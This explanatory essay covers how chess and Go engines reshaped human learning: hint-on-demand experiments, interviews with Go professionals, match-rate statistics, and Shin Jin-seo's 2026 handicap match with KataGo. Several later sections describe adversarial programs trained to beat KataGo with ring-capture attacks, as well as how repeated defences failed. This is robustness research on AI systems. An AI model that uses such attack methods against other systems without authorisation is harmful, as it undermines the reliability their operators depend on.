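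Explaining what the puzzles for one concept have in common is harder. The method produces a list of weights with no written description, and the grandmasters never saw a label. The researchers wrote the descriptions in the paper, and they admit that these may not fully capture the concepts and that the connection between two of their own examples is not obvious. They also charted how the discovered concepts relate to known ones. The concept behind the bishop detour was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links do little to specify what the concept is.

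No grandmaster in the study stated a new concept precisely enough for another player to use it, but the players only had to summarize their thinking on each puzzle. They may have learned to recognize a kind of position without being able to define it, as people do with faces. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. In those cases they had seen the idea and misjudged its value, so a verbal definition of the concept might not have helped.

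### Rationed help and help on demand

The grandmasters could not choose when to see the solutions. Players who study at home usually can, and in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested how that choice affects learning. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), their 216 subjects belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. This background does not make them comparable to professionals. They earned a base payment of $10 and bonuses of up to $150.

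All of them trained for 12 weeks on the same app, alongside their usual coaching, by playing an engine set to their own level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the app told players at critical moments that the position contained an optimal move, without revealing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. One group, selected at random, received only these alerts and feedback. The other group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

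The group with rationed help improved by 64 percent, while the group with the button improved by 30 percent, less than half as much. If both groups started at the same level, the players with the button finished about 21 percent below the others (1.30 / 1.64 = 0.79), which is still a big difference. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that a gap remained in follow-up tests weeks later.

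Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players who could press a button for AI help did better in the training games but worse once they had to play without it. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The players without the button kept improving and eventually did just as well in the training games. For most of the 12 weeks, the training results made the on-demand version look better, although it taught less.

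Players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made the training less rewarding. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would alone have reduced a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, which would explain a little under half of the shortfall. The rest would have to come from players learning less per game.

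Poulidis and his colleagues attribute this to the loss of productive struggle, which is work on problems that are hard but within a player's reach. Requests for help in such positions were associated with the learning losses, while requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomized who had the button but the players decided when to press it. Someone who asks for help with a manageable problem may be tired or bored, and would have learned less from that game anyway.

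Easy access to the answer during play limited how much players improved, but the experiment doesn't show that engine help is harmful in general, since both groups had it and both improved. Glessmer notes that they also improved more than club members who didn't use the app, though those members hadn't been randomly assigned to go without it.

### Skill, motivation and professionals

The players understood the problem but pressed the button anyway. Some told the researchers that it wouldn't help them beat humans later, and when asked what they would choose for future training, 40 percent of those who had the button picked a version with no tips. Stronger players overused the button as much as weaker ones did. The button reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even they learned less than similar players without it.

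The experiment doesn't show that professionals suffer in the same way from analysis programs that display the best move all the time. Even the strongest players in a chess club are far from professional level, and professionals are much more motivated than almost anyone in the sample. They also use engines differently. A professional who reviews her own game has already thought about each position, sometimes for half an hour, before the engine shows her a better move, which is similar to what the rationed group did. Preparing an opening by stepping through the engine's first choices, or looking at the blue spot before forming an opinion, is closer to what the group with the button did. The experiment supports Morse's habit of predicting first and checking afterwards, but it can't show how much a professional loses by skipping the prediction.

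### Answers and explanations

The button gave players an explanation along with the move, and they still learned less. An explanation therefore doesn't make up for seeing the answer too early, which matters for plans to make engines better teachers by adding explanations to their moves.

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) tested whether explanations help people learn chess. Sixty non-experts were randomly assigned to four conditions and took part on three consecutive days. Each day they played three test games, three games with instruction, and three more test games, all from positions that took about six moves to finish. The players improved significantly from day to day, but practice alone could explain this. With about 15 people per condition and such short games, the study also provides little evidence about the long-term judgments that engines explain worst.

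Evidence from outside chess suggests that people learn more from explanations that leave them something to work out. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who saw only an AI's explanation scored 0.342 on a measure of learning, against 0.138 for people who received minimal feedback on their answers. People whose feedback included an explanation scored about as high, at 0.320. A second experiment with 270 participants showed the same pattern. A chess engine could similarly point out that Black's king will be weak once a pawn has moved, and leave the player to find the bishop move that provokes the pawn move.

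Players can also produce the explanations themselves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain their own reasoning moderately improved learning. Their own explanations sometimes worked better than ones they were given. A professional facing a move that the engine can't explain may therefore benefit from trying to work out the reason, even without an official answer. She still has to test her explanation, because it may be false.

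### When help replaces effort

Education researchers distinguish instrumental help, which gives learners just enough to continue, from executive help, which completes the problem or next step for them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports that executive help tends to be followed by poorer learning. The chess app's alerts were instrumental help, and its button offered executive help. AlphaZero's continuations also gave the grandmasters complete solutions, but only after they had tried the puzzles themselves. Evidently, a full answer can teach something when it follows a serious attempt.

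*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a related pattern with logic puzzles. People requested more AI help when it was cheap. In a later round without help, those who had used it solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Part of this difference may have existed beforehand, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. People also did better with AI help than they did afterwards on their own, as players had in the chess experiment's training games.

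On-demand help doesn't always reduce learning. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) covers two five-week physics experiments with 387 students, in which high achievers who controlled their own AI feedback improved by 0.378 standard deviations. In the chess study, on-demand help reduced learning even for skilled players. One possible reason is that a physics student who reads an explanation of a method still has to apply it to the next problem, whereas a chess player who is shown the move has no decision left to make. The studies differ too much in subjects and measures to be sure that this explains the results.

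Small constraints can affect how well players learn. In *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame*, some chess novices freely decided how many moves to study again, while others had to select at least two per exercise. The second group did better during the learning phase. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second delay before an engine's hint appears. A professional can create her own delay by covering the engine's choices until she has written down her move and her reason for it. Teachers who warn about dependence on engines often recommend something similar.

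## What professionals say they can and cannot explain

Professionals choose when to look at the engine's answer, whereas researchers made that choice for players in the chess experiments. The only way to learn how professionals decide is to ask them. They can also describe how they train and why they chose a move, which game records don't show. But people often misjudge how they learned something, and journalists mostly interview players who have become famous. Age also affects players' answers. Lee Sedol was 33 when AlphaGo beat him and had a lifetime of knowledge that might lose its value, while Shin Jin-seo was still a teenager.

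### Moves that top players do not understand

Much of the recent testimony comes from *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Michelle Kim's February 2026 report from Seoul for MIT Technology Review. Griffin (2026) reposted it in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. The report describes professionals who train to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know what the moves are for. Shin told Kim that he constantly thinks about why the engine chose a move. He compared his match preparation, which takes up most of his waking hours, to an ascetic practice.

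Kim Chae-young, one of the world's top female players, learned Go from her father, also a professional. She says the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong, and that she needed time to abandon what she had learned. Neither she nor Shin understands all the engine's moves. It seems to her to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and she learns from it more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning through each move.

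If she is right about how she learns, any reason she gives for such a move comes after the feeling and may be wrong even when the move is good. She is describing trained instinct, which a match rate can't distinguish from understanding or memory.

Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players can imitate the engine's moves but haven't yet deduced the general principles behind them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had much the same difficulty.

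Lee said at a conference in September 2026 that a player who understands about three of every ten moves an engine proposes can be among the top-ranked (Jang, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). His figure was a guess, and the article doesn't explain what counts as understanding a move. Shin says in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that top players have memorized most of the blue spots, presumably meaning those in the opening. If both are roughly right, the best players have memorized many more of the engine's moves than they understand.

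Shin believes players succeed by analyzing the moves they memorize and making them their own, and that anyone who thinks the best imitator wins hasn't thought deeply about Go. As the top-ranked player, he has a reason to favor this explanation of his success. It is still plausible, because almost every game has departed from all recorded sequences by move 21, and the players then have to find most of their moves themselves.

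Some observers think the search for reasons is valuable in itself. Kim Tae-hoon, a professor at Sogang University, told Segye Ilbo that engines propose moves people would hardly think of, and that players broaden their thinking as they try to understand those moves (*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*). Lee said something similar in September, when he described players who had studied engines for years and then begun to play human Go again. The measured concentration of corner patterns doesn't refute this, since players can consider more kinds of moves than before and still play the same few. The data also ends in 2021, too early to test what Lee says about recent games.

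### What the match rates measure

According to the MIT Technology Review report, Shin's match rate of 37.5 percent and the average of 28.5 percent come from a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is the Korean name for Go). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* repeats only Shin's figure, to illustrate players copying the engine's moves instead of developing their own style. A match rate alone can't show that players are doing this, and it means little without a description of how the researchers counted matching moves.

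In a 2023 study of games since 1950, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that about 40 percent of moves matched KataGo's first choice. They must have counted matches differently from the study that measured Shin Jin-seo's current rate, because otherwise professionals who had mostly never seen a strong engine matched one more often than he does now. That is hardly believable, since other researchers have found that match rates rose steeply once engines appeared.

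One difference between the 2023 study and the league's figures may be which moves they include. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, while Michelle Kim's report doesn't specify which moves the league's figures cover. Suppose a professional makes 110 moves in a game and matches the engine on half of her first 30 and a quarter of the other 80. Her match rate is 50 percent for the first 60 moves of the game, 30 of which are hers, but 32 percent for the whole game (35 / 110).

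The count of matches also depends on the engine's settings. If the engine rates two moves at 50.2 and 50.1 percent, a longer search may reverse their order and turn a match into a miss. A newer version may also rank a different move first. The count would be much higher if the league accepted any of the engine's top three choices, and the report gives no details on this either.

The comparison between Shin and his colleagues is sounder, provided the league used the same method for everyone. A nine-point difference means that about ten more of his moves match the engine's in a game where he makes 110. Some of that lead would probably exist even if nobody had ever studied with an engine, because stronger players find more of the best moves.

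### Lee Sedol on art and strength

Lee told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". In August 2026 he told Yeon (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, that art has no right answer and shouldn't have one, but that after the engines arrived he was in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had expected to advance the game's technique and inspire other players by showing them new directions. He saw no way to do that once he had to understand and follow an engine, so his profession lost its meaning for him.

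Lee Sedol retired in 2019. A year later he said on Korean television that AlphaGo had influenced the decision, as Kim reported at the time in *Lee Sedol*. His early and late accounts agree, which matters because people often reinterpret a decision years afterwards.

At the conference in September 2026, Lee, who won 50 tournaments, compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth. He said he would now need a handicap against Shin, and attributed the gap to the enormous progress of engines. This concession doesn't contradict what he says about art, because someone can believe that an answer key makes players stronger and also that it takes away the reason for playing.

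Lee is a good judge of how far behind Shin he is, but he is less reliable about why. He is in his forties and stopped competing seven years ago, while Shin is 26 and plays all year, so the gap between them would be large by now even without engines.

Lee also emphasizes different things depending on who has invited him. In *8 years later*, published on Google's blog, Lee (2024) wrote that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. In March 2026 he demonstrated a Go program at an event held by the AI company Enhans, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying that AI in teaching could make the game easier to take up. Michelle Kim's report, which contains much gloomier quotations, had appeared less than two weeks earlier. Lee may well believe all of these statements. His remarks about losing his purpose are more convincing, because he repeated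 them in August in an interview that advertised an AI conference, even though a cheerful story would have suited his hosts better.

Lee isn't alone in this. The novelist and former journalist Jang Kang-myoung interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts for a book about the years after AlphaGo. According to Margins, they had to erase theories they had known all their lives and relearn the game from an engine, and they lost the pride of being its highest authorities. A bookseller's note in Librairie Coréenne's *The future came first* says that some players benefited, but that players were generally overwhelmed or had to go along with the change. Jang interviewed a much broader group than any newspaper has, though he was also writing to warn about what AI may do to other professions, including his own.

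Younger players regret the loss of variety too. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, told a Chinese news outlet in 2021 that the endlessly repeated openings were tiring and painful to watch, and that he felt exactly as the fans did. He was then in his early twenties and still competing.

### Shin Jin-seo's years with the blue spot

Shin told Dong-A Ilbo, in *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름”* (2026), that he had learned from the games of older Korean champions and at first saw no reason to follow engine moves he didn't understand. He then lost several times to players who had studied the engines' games. In 2018 he changed his mind, and for the next two or three years he spent about 90 percent of his study time with the engine. He compared the move he wanted to play with the engine's top choice, marked by a blue spot, and tried to work out why the engine rated it higher.

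His dates fit the finding that Korean professionals improved markedly only after open engines arrived. One player's memory can't confirm a statistical result, but it may explain part of the delay. At least one very talented teenager didn't want to copy moves that made no sense to him.

At 18, when he was studying engines most intensively, Shin lost to HanDol, a Korean engine, and told reporters that there had been a big difference in judgment. According to Aju News, he thought it would be difficult for his generation to win even if they worked hard. Judgment, the weakness he identified, is the part of the engine's skill that comes with the fewest explanations.

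In the Dong-A Ilbo interview, Shin also says that the blue spot is not always the answer. His example is a choice between nearly equal moves, not an engine mistake. If one middle-game move has a win rate of 50 percent and another 49, he says, the difference hardly affects the result, and a person must decide which move suits the game as a whole. In his view, a player's style still shows in such decisions. This leaves a professional real freedom, but within limits set by the engine's evaluations, because she relies on them to know that the second move lowers the win rate by only one percentage point.

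Shin finds daring play harder than it used to be. He says a player who takes a large risk and falls behind is much less likely to come back than before the engines, presumably because opponents now make fewer mistakes when they are ahead. Researchers could test this with game records by comparing how often players with a 30 percent chance of winning at move 100 went on to win before and after 2017.

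At an event for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, Shin said that everyone studies with AI now, but that AI looks only for answers that win, and players should also think about why they play. He used to play to win, and now he wants to play Go that he can explain, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*. This suggests that he cannot yet explain all his moves. Playing to win can also conflict with playing Go he can explain. To beat KataGo with a handicap that July, he gave up his own style and played purely to win, which he found very hard.

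### Pupils who start with the engine

Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who runs a Go school in Seoul, teaches about 30 pupils between 11 and 19 who hope to turn professional. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that many children now first encounter Go through an engine. He values engines for reviewing games because they give the right answer quickly and easily, but he fears that children who keep getting answers this way will lose the ability to think for themselves. If they immerse themselves in engines before they have a basic understanding and a style of their own, they may only be able to solve problems they already know.

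Ryu watches pupils every day, which few researchers do. But he has no similar group of pupils who don't use engines to compare them with, and engines compete with teachers for pupils' attention. The chess app experiment supports his worry, at least for club players.

*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay by people who taught at a Go school, concludes from cheating cases and students' confessions that students used engines mainly out of idle curiosity and laziness. They would set out to play a normal game, get stuck on a difficult or annoying move, and turn to the engine. Few seem to have planned to cheat. The club players who had the button in the chess experiment fell into the same habit.

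Kyunghyang Shinmun interviewed two young players who limit their reliance on engines. Shin Da-bin, who is 17 and has studied Go for 14 years, thinks engines give excellent model answers that people can't fully understand, so she considers it more important to grasp concepts and apply them. Kim Jeong-hyun, who is ten, uses an engine only briefly before tournaments to check openings and prefers to gain experience in real games. He won the junior division of a world youth championship last year, so a child can evidently still reach that level with little help from an engine.

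Hu Yuqing, one of China's strongest amateurs, judges who benefits from engines by strength rather than age. He told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that engines are indispensable for amateurs of 6-dan and above, a high amateur rank, but of little use below 4-dan. An engine displays only win rates, point margins and recommended moves, and how much a player can learn from them depends on what she already understands. Someone who just memorizes the moves knows what to play but not why, and hardly improves.

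Hu's and Ryu's accounts both imply that pupils need some knowledge of the game from elsewhere before an engine can teach them more. Hu's threshold seems too strict as a general rule. The chess app's users were well below professional level and still improved, though the app explained the better moves.

Nie Weiping, the leading Chinese player of the 1980s, said after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that all the human masters tied together couldn't beat the computer. He later installed an AI training system in his school. Until his death he encouraged pupils to use it to break out of fixed ways of thinking, but warned that relying on it too much would make their openings alike. Lee Chang-ho, the dominant player of the 1990s, similarly advises players in Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026) not to simply follow the engine's move, but to ask why it arose and make it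 their own.

Nearly every professional who talks about engines gives this advice, and it is probably good, but none of them explains how a pupil would notice that she had failed to follow it. A reason she has made up can feel as much her own as a correct one, and as long as she plays the engine's move, she can't tell from her results which kind she has.

### Study groups, teachers and broadcasts

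The Korean research circle that declined after 2016 was called Sosohoe. SheepNav's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reproduces the opening of Michelle Kim's report, which describes rooms in the Korean Go governing body's building in eastern Seoul that were once full of the clatter of Go stones. Engines may not be the only cause of the circle's decline. Shin says many domestic tournaments have disappeared and Korean Go is in a slump, which would also give players fewer reasons to meet.

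Korean pupils once lived in a professional's house and learned manners along with technique. Schools run by well-known players later took over most of the training, and pupils can now study alone with an engine. Ryu still insists on greetings and respect for opponents. Pupils who lived with a professional also heard strong players disagree, which taught them that a confident judgment could be wrong. Pupils are less likely to learn this from an engine that beats everyone they know.

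Professionals used to supply the right answers when they taught. Engines now do that, so a teacher's main task is to explain analysis she did not produce. Segye Ilbo reports that people still cannot accurately interpret many engine moves, so she often cannot explain them. But a good teacher can say which moves she finds clear and which she recommends only because the engine does, and pupils would benefit from knowing the difference.

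An official of the governing body told Segye Ilbo that fights in the centre of the board are becoming more common because people can't follow an engine's plan all the way. At some point they leave its sequence, the official said, and a central fight often breaks out then. Game records can't reveal this kind of reason. It may explain part of the rise in entangled positions that Cerioli and colleagues measured, but not how that rise began.

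Preparation has also changed. According to Jang, professionals used to spend the day before a game resting or looking through game records, and now practise with an engine almost until play begins. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that a free day would once have been for rest. He also prepares to be unpredictable, since every opponent can analyse his games with the same program, and he describes world finals as fierce contests to keep the opponent from reading one's moves. Some unusual moves in recent games may therefore be attempts to hide preparation, although a researcher with only the game records might take them for creativity or errors.

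Spectators now follow a game largely through its win rate. When Shin won his last game against KataGo, Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) put his steady 99 percent win rate in the headline, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI의 ‘완벽함’ 이긴 ‘인간 자유의지’* gave the same figure just below the headline. Shin welcomes the use of win rates because, he says, Go was hard to follow and now has something like the score in football or baseball.

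Unlike a football score, however, a win rate is only a forecast. A beginner watching at home can see that a move lowered a player's win rate by ten points before either player knows it, but she can't tell from the number what was wrong with the move and still needs a commentator to explain it. Park Jeong-sang, a Korean professional who commentates on games, told Michelle Kim that fans don't much enjoy games between two engines because the games are too complex to follow and have too few mistakes to be exciting.

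### Women and outsiders

Female professionals in Korea long had less access to the best training, because the strongest players studied and competed in male circles. Nam says women's training conditions are much better now that they can study with engines. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs in 2024 as the only woman in the competition.

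These results are impressive, but they concern two exceptional players. A comparison of women's and men's ratings before and after 2017 would be better evidence. Chess does support the general idea that an engine helps people more if they can't easily find a strong opponent, since players in countries with few tournaments gained most from early computers.

Kim Chae-young describes a psychological effect of engines that ratings wouldn't show. She couldn't tell how strong the top men were, and they felt invincible. When she analysed their games with an engine, she saw that they made mistakes and that their moves weren't always brilliant, which broke what she calls a psychological barrier. She could thus use the engine, which had taken away Lee's authority as a master, to check the authority of others, and for this she needed only reliable verdicts, not explanations.

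In Matovic's *Article* (2026), a computer-chess forum discussion of Michelle Kim's report, one participant asked why engines had not narrowed the gap between men and women in chess as they had in Go. Another suggested that Go had been less open to women in some countries, especially at the top, where pupils lived in the master's house. If so, engines removed an obstacle that was smaller in chess to begin with. This explanation is reasonable, but both participants were guessing.

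Shin told Dong-A Ilbo that reaching the top used to require outstanding talent, but that anyone who studies engines hard enough can now establish themselves there, and that the general level has risen and become more even. Lee disagrees that it has become more even, and says the gaps between players have widened greatly because some use engines better than others. Shin and Lee may be talking about different parts of the game. Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals gained more in the opening, where everyone can learn the same moves. A participant in the chess forum objected that even learning opening moves favours the best players if they also have the best memories. Nobody has measured whether the gaps have grown in the middle game, where understanding should matter more.

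### Japan and chess

Japanese Go professionals could help to explain why their openings improved less than those of players in China and South Korea. They might have started using engines later, or been less willing to give up familiar patterns. Shogi, or Japanese chess, went through the same shock at about the same time. In the lecture *人工知能について思うこと*, the shogi professional Kimura recalls that the holder of the Meijin title, one of the game's highest honours, lost to a program in an official match the year before. The organizers chose five hours of thinking time because three seemed short and six would tire a human. Kimura thought these conditions allowed a person to play at full strength, so he had no excuse for the defeat.

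Chess professionals have had superhuman programs for longer than Go professionals, and they talk more about memorized moves than mysterious ones. When Magnus Carlsen declined to defend his world title after 2021, he cited a lack of motivation, according to Jacobs. Lee gave a similar reason for retiring, but Carlsen had other formats to move to. When Praggnanandhaa chose his rare reply to the Ruy Lopez in 2024, Peter Leko called himself "speechless" on air. Leko, a former title challenger, was surprised that anyone would play the move, though it was not hard for him to understand.

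A reply to the essay on Go players and AI describes chess players who memorize long sequences of computer moves and flounder as soon as the game leaves their preparation. This is an outsider's impression, but Ryu is afraid of producing players like these. The writer of the reply nevertheless believes the evidence for better play is stronger in chess than in Go.

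## Human judgment tested against engines and alongside them

Games can sometimes show whether professionals would notice an engine's mistake, which their statements about engines can't. If a player thinks a group of stones is doomed while the engine rates it safe, and the group is then captured, the capture proves her right without another engine's confirmation. Clear cases are rare, and the most famous one is less clear than it looks.

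### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol had lost the match to AlphaGo before their fourth game in 2016. He was behind in that game too, and AlphaGo's Black stones dominated the centre. With move 78 he wedged a White stone between two of them. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000, so the search had hardly examined it.

Hassabis said during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong with its reply, move 79. Its estimated win rate was still about 70 percent then and fell only around move 87, so it had misjudged the position for about eight moves. It then played several clearly bad moves and eventually resigned.

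Lee said afterwards that the wedge was the only move he could see. Later analysis showed that it doesn't work if Black answers correctly, and when Lee retired in 2019 he attributed the win to a bug in the program. AlphaGo failed to solve the problem he set, but that doesn't mean he knew its evaluation was wrong. He couldn't see that evaluation, and a losing player has good reason to complicate the game whether or not the engine has a weakness there.

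Lee lost the fifth game, so he had evidently not found a reliable way to beat AlphaGo. But his win in the fourth shows that a professional who had learned Go entirely from humans could reach a position that the best engine of the day misread. Nobody can repeat the experiment with today's top players, because they have all trained with engines. Shin Jin-seo also doubts that Lee's approach would still work. Before his own match in 2026, he told Korea JoongAng Daily that in the AlphaGo era a clever move could lure an engine into a mistake, "but now you have to meet it with skill".

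### Finding a mistake by computer

In 2022, a program rather than a professional found a trick that works repeatedly against KataGo, an engine much stronger than AlphaGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained the program solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The program started from random play and learned only from its own moves in games against that copy. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when reading ahead, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

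The first weakness the attacking program found was almost a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, when KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked in more than 99 percent of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, then retrained the attacking program.

This time the attacker learned to capture rings. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. Unless KataGo defends in time, the attacker can fill the last empty points next to the ring and take all its stones off the board. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

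Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it evaluates before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to the attacking program. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it is a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it easily because they notice that their ring of stones is in danger and defend it.

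### A plan that people could copy

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the program's games and then tried the plan himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a human professional would almost always beat any opponent. In one of the even games, the ring could no longer escape after move 189, but the bot did not resign until move 237.

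He had to build the inner group, lure the bot into surrounding it, surround the ring in turn, and keep enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. This takes skill, but it doesn't require reading further ahead than KataGo. The details matter more for some weaknesses than for others. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news article about the earlier passing trick, reports that a beginner could beat the attacking program but could not beat KataGo by copying the program's moves.

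The ring plan also worked against engines the program had never played. The program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another strong engine. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The researchers didn't publish comparable win rates for these human games, but a person who understands the ring's purpose can adjust when an engine responds differently.

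Professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the flaw. Any professional could have judged the ring correctly if shown the position without the win rate. But strong players rarely let such a ring form in a serious game, so these positions hardly ever came up in reviews. If one had, the screen would have shown a nearly certain win for the ring's owner. A player reviewing her own mistakes looks where the win rate drops, so she would have had little reason to study the position.

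The attacking program needed no insight to find KataGo's weakness. It trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one high-end graphics processor, a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo, and kept whatever won. A professional can't play that many games, and has little reason to spend even an afternoon on absurd moves that lose to the engine nearly every time. The people involved already knew enough to correct KataGo's mistakes, but they didn't know where to look for them.

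### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, about one in 1,250, from ring positions. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker against the repaired versions, using about half as much computing again as its original training had taken. The retrained attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

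Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more extensive repairs would work better. They attacked two later KataGo networks, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long, and built two defended engines of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, because the usual type might evaluate large groups with rules that only work locally.

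| Engine under attack | Defence | Games won by a newly trained ring attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97 percent | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 47 percent | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 65 percent | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56 percent | 65,536 |
| Nine-round version | Repeated attack and defence | 42 percent | 65,536 |
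| Transformer version | Different type of network | 78 percent | 65,536 |

Every engine in the table lost a large share of its games to some new version of the same plan, and a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand. The rows aren't a ranking, since the attackers trained for different lengths of time and the engines searched to different depths.

Tseng and colleagues also found one new weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, predicting that it would capture one back, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

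The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside. Humans can defend against all the variants about equally easily, because the explanation "this group is surrounded, count its empty points" covers every one. KataGo learned to handle the variants it had trained on, then failed against the next one. Critics have accused Go professionals of learning an engine's moves without the reasons for them, a criticism that applies more to KataGo in the case of ring attacks.

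Since the transformer version failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never face a proper attack on a big ring, so its misjudgment of big rings may never be corrected. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper network would solve the problem. They also note that blocking a known attack took little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them, so training against more attacks might eventually be enough.

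Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz in August 2026 that the best-known ring attacks no longer work against KataGo, and that he believes it has many other weaknesses. The first claim is an informed opinion that no published test of the 2025 or 2026 networks confirms. It fits Tseng and colleagues' findings, because each of their repairs also stopped the attacks already known. Morse adds that rings became famous partly because they were so easy for people to understand, and that other patterns KataGo misreads may be less simple.

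People still find KataGo's mistakes without training a program to do it. According to Morse, members of an online computer-Go community collect positions that KataGo misreads, mostly very complicated questions of whether a group lives or dies, so that the developers can add them to its training. A player can check a claim that KataGo has misread a position by playing the sequence out, so such claims are a much better test of whether people can judge independently of the engine than a dispute over half a point in the opening.

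### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin played KataGo in July 2026 without using any of these attacks. Morse thinks Shin could have tried them, but that it would have been lame. The organizers held the match to mark ten years since AlphaGo's victory. Shin got two handicap stones and KataGo got half a point of compensation, which gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, wrote after the first game that Shin chose two stones himself because he thought three would make him the favourite.

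The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to answer within 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while he thought. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*, KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. This is modest equipment for a laboratory, though powerful for a home.

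Another setting, KataGo's handicap mode, may have mattered more. Its developers trained this mode by having a version with a lot of search play one with much less, so it tends to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer wrongly. Morse says that the organizers toned such features down for the match. In its ordinary mode, KataGo chooses moves as if it were playing another KataGo, against which a risky move from 18 points behind gains nothing. Shin told The Korea Times that the engine's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect and didn't take desperate risks when it was behind.

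Shin had prepared by playing an engine of similar strength. He said at a press conference that at first he couldn't win any games with two stones, but that he began to win more as he practised. (International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports him as saying that he had never beaten such an engine in practice. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him directly, so its version is probably right.) He put his chances below 10 percent if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70 percent if he could reach the endgame, so he planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead.

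### The three games

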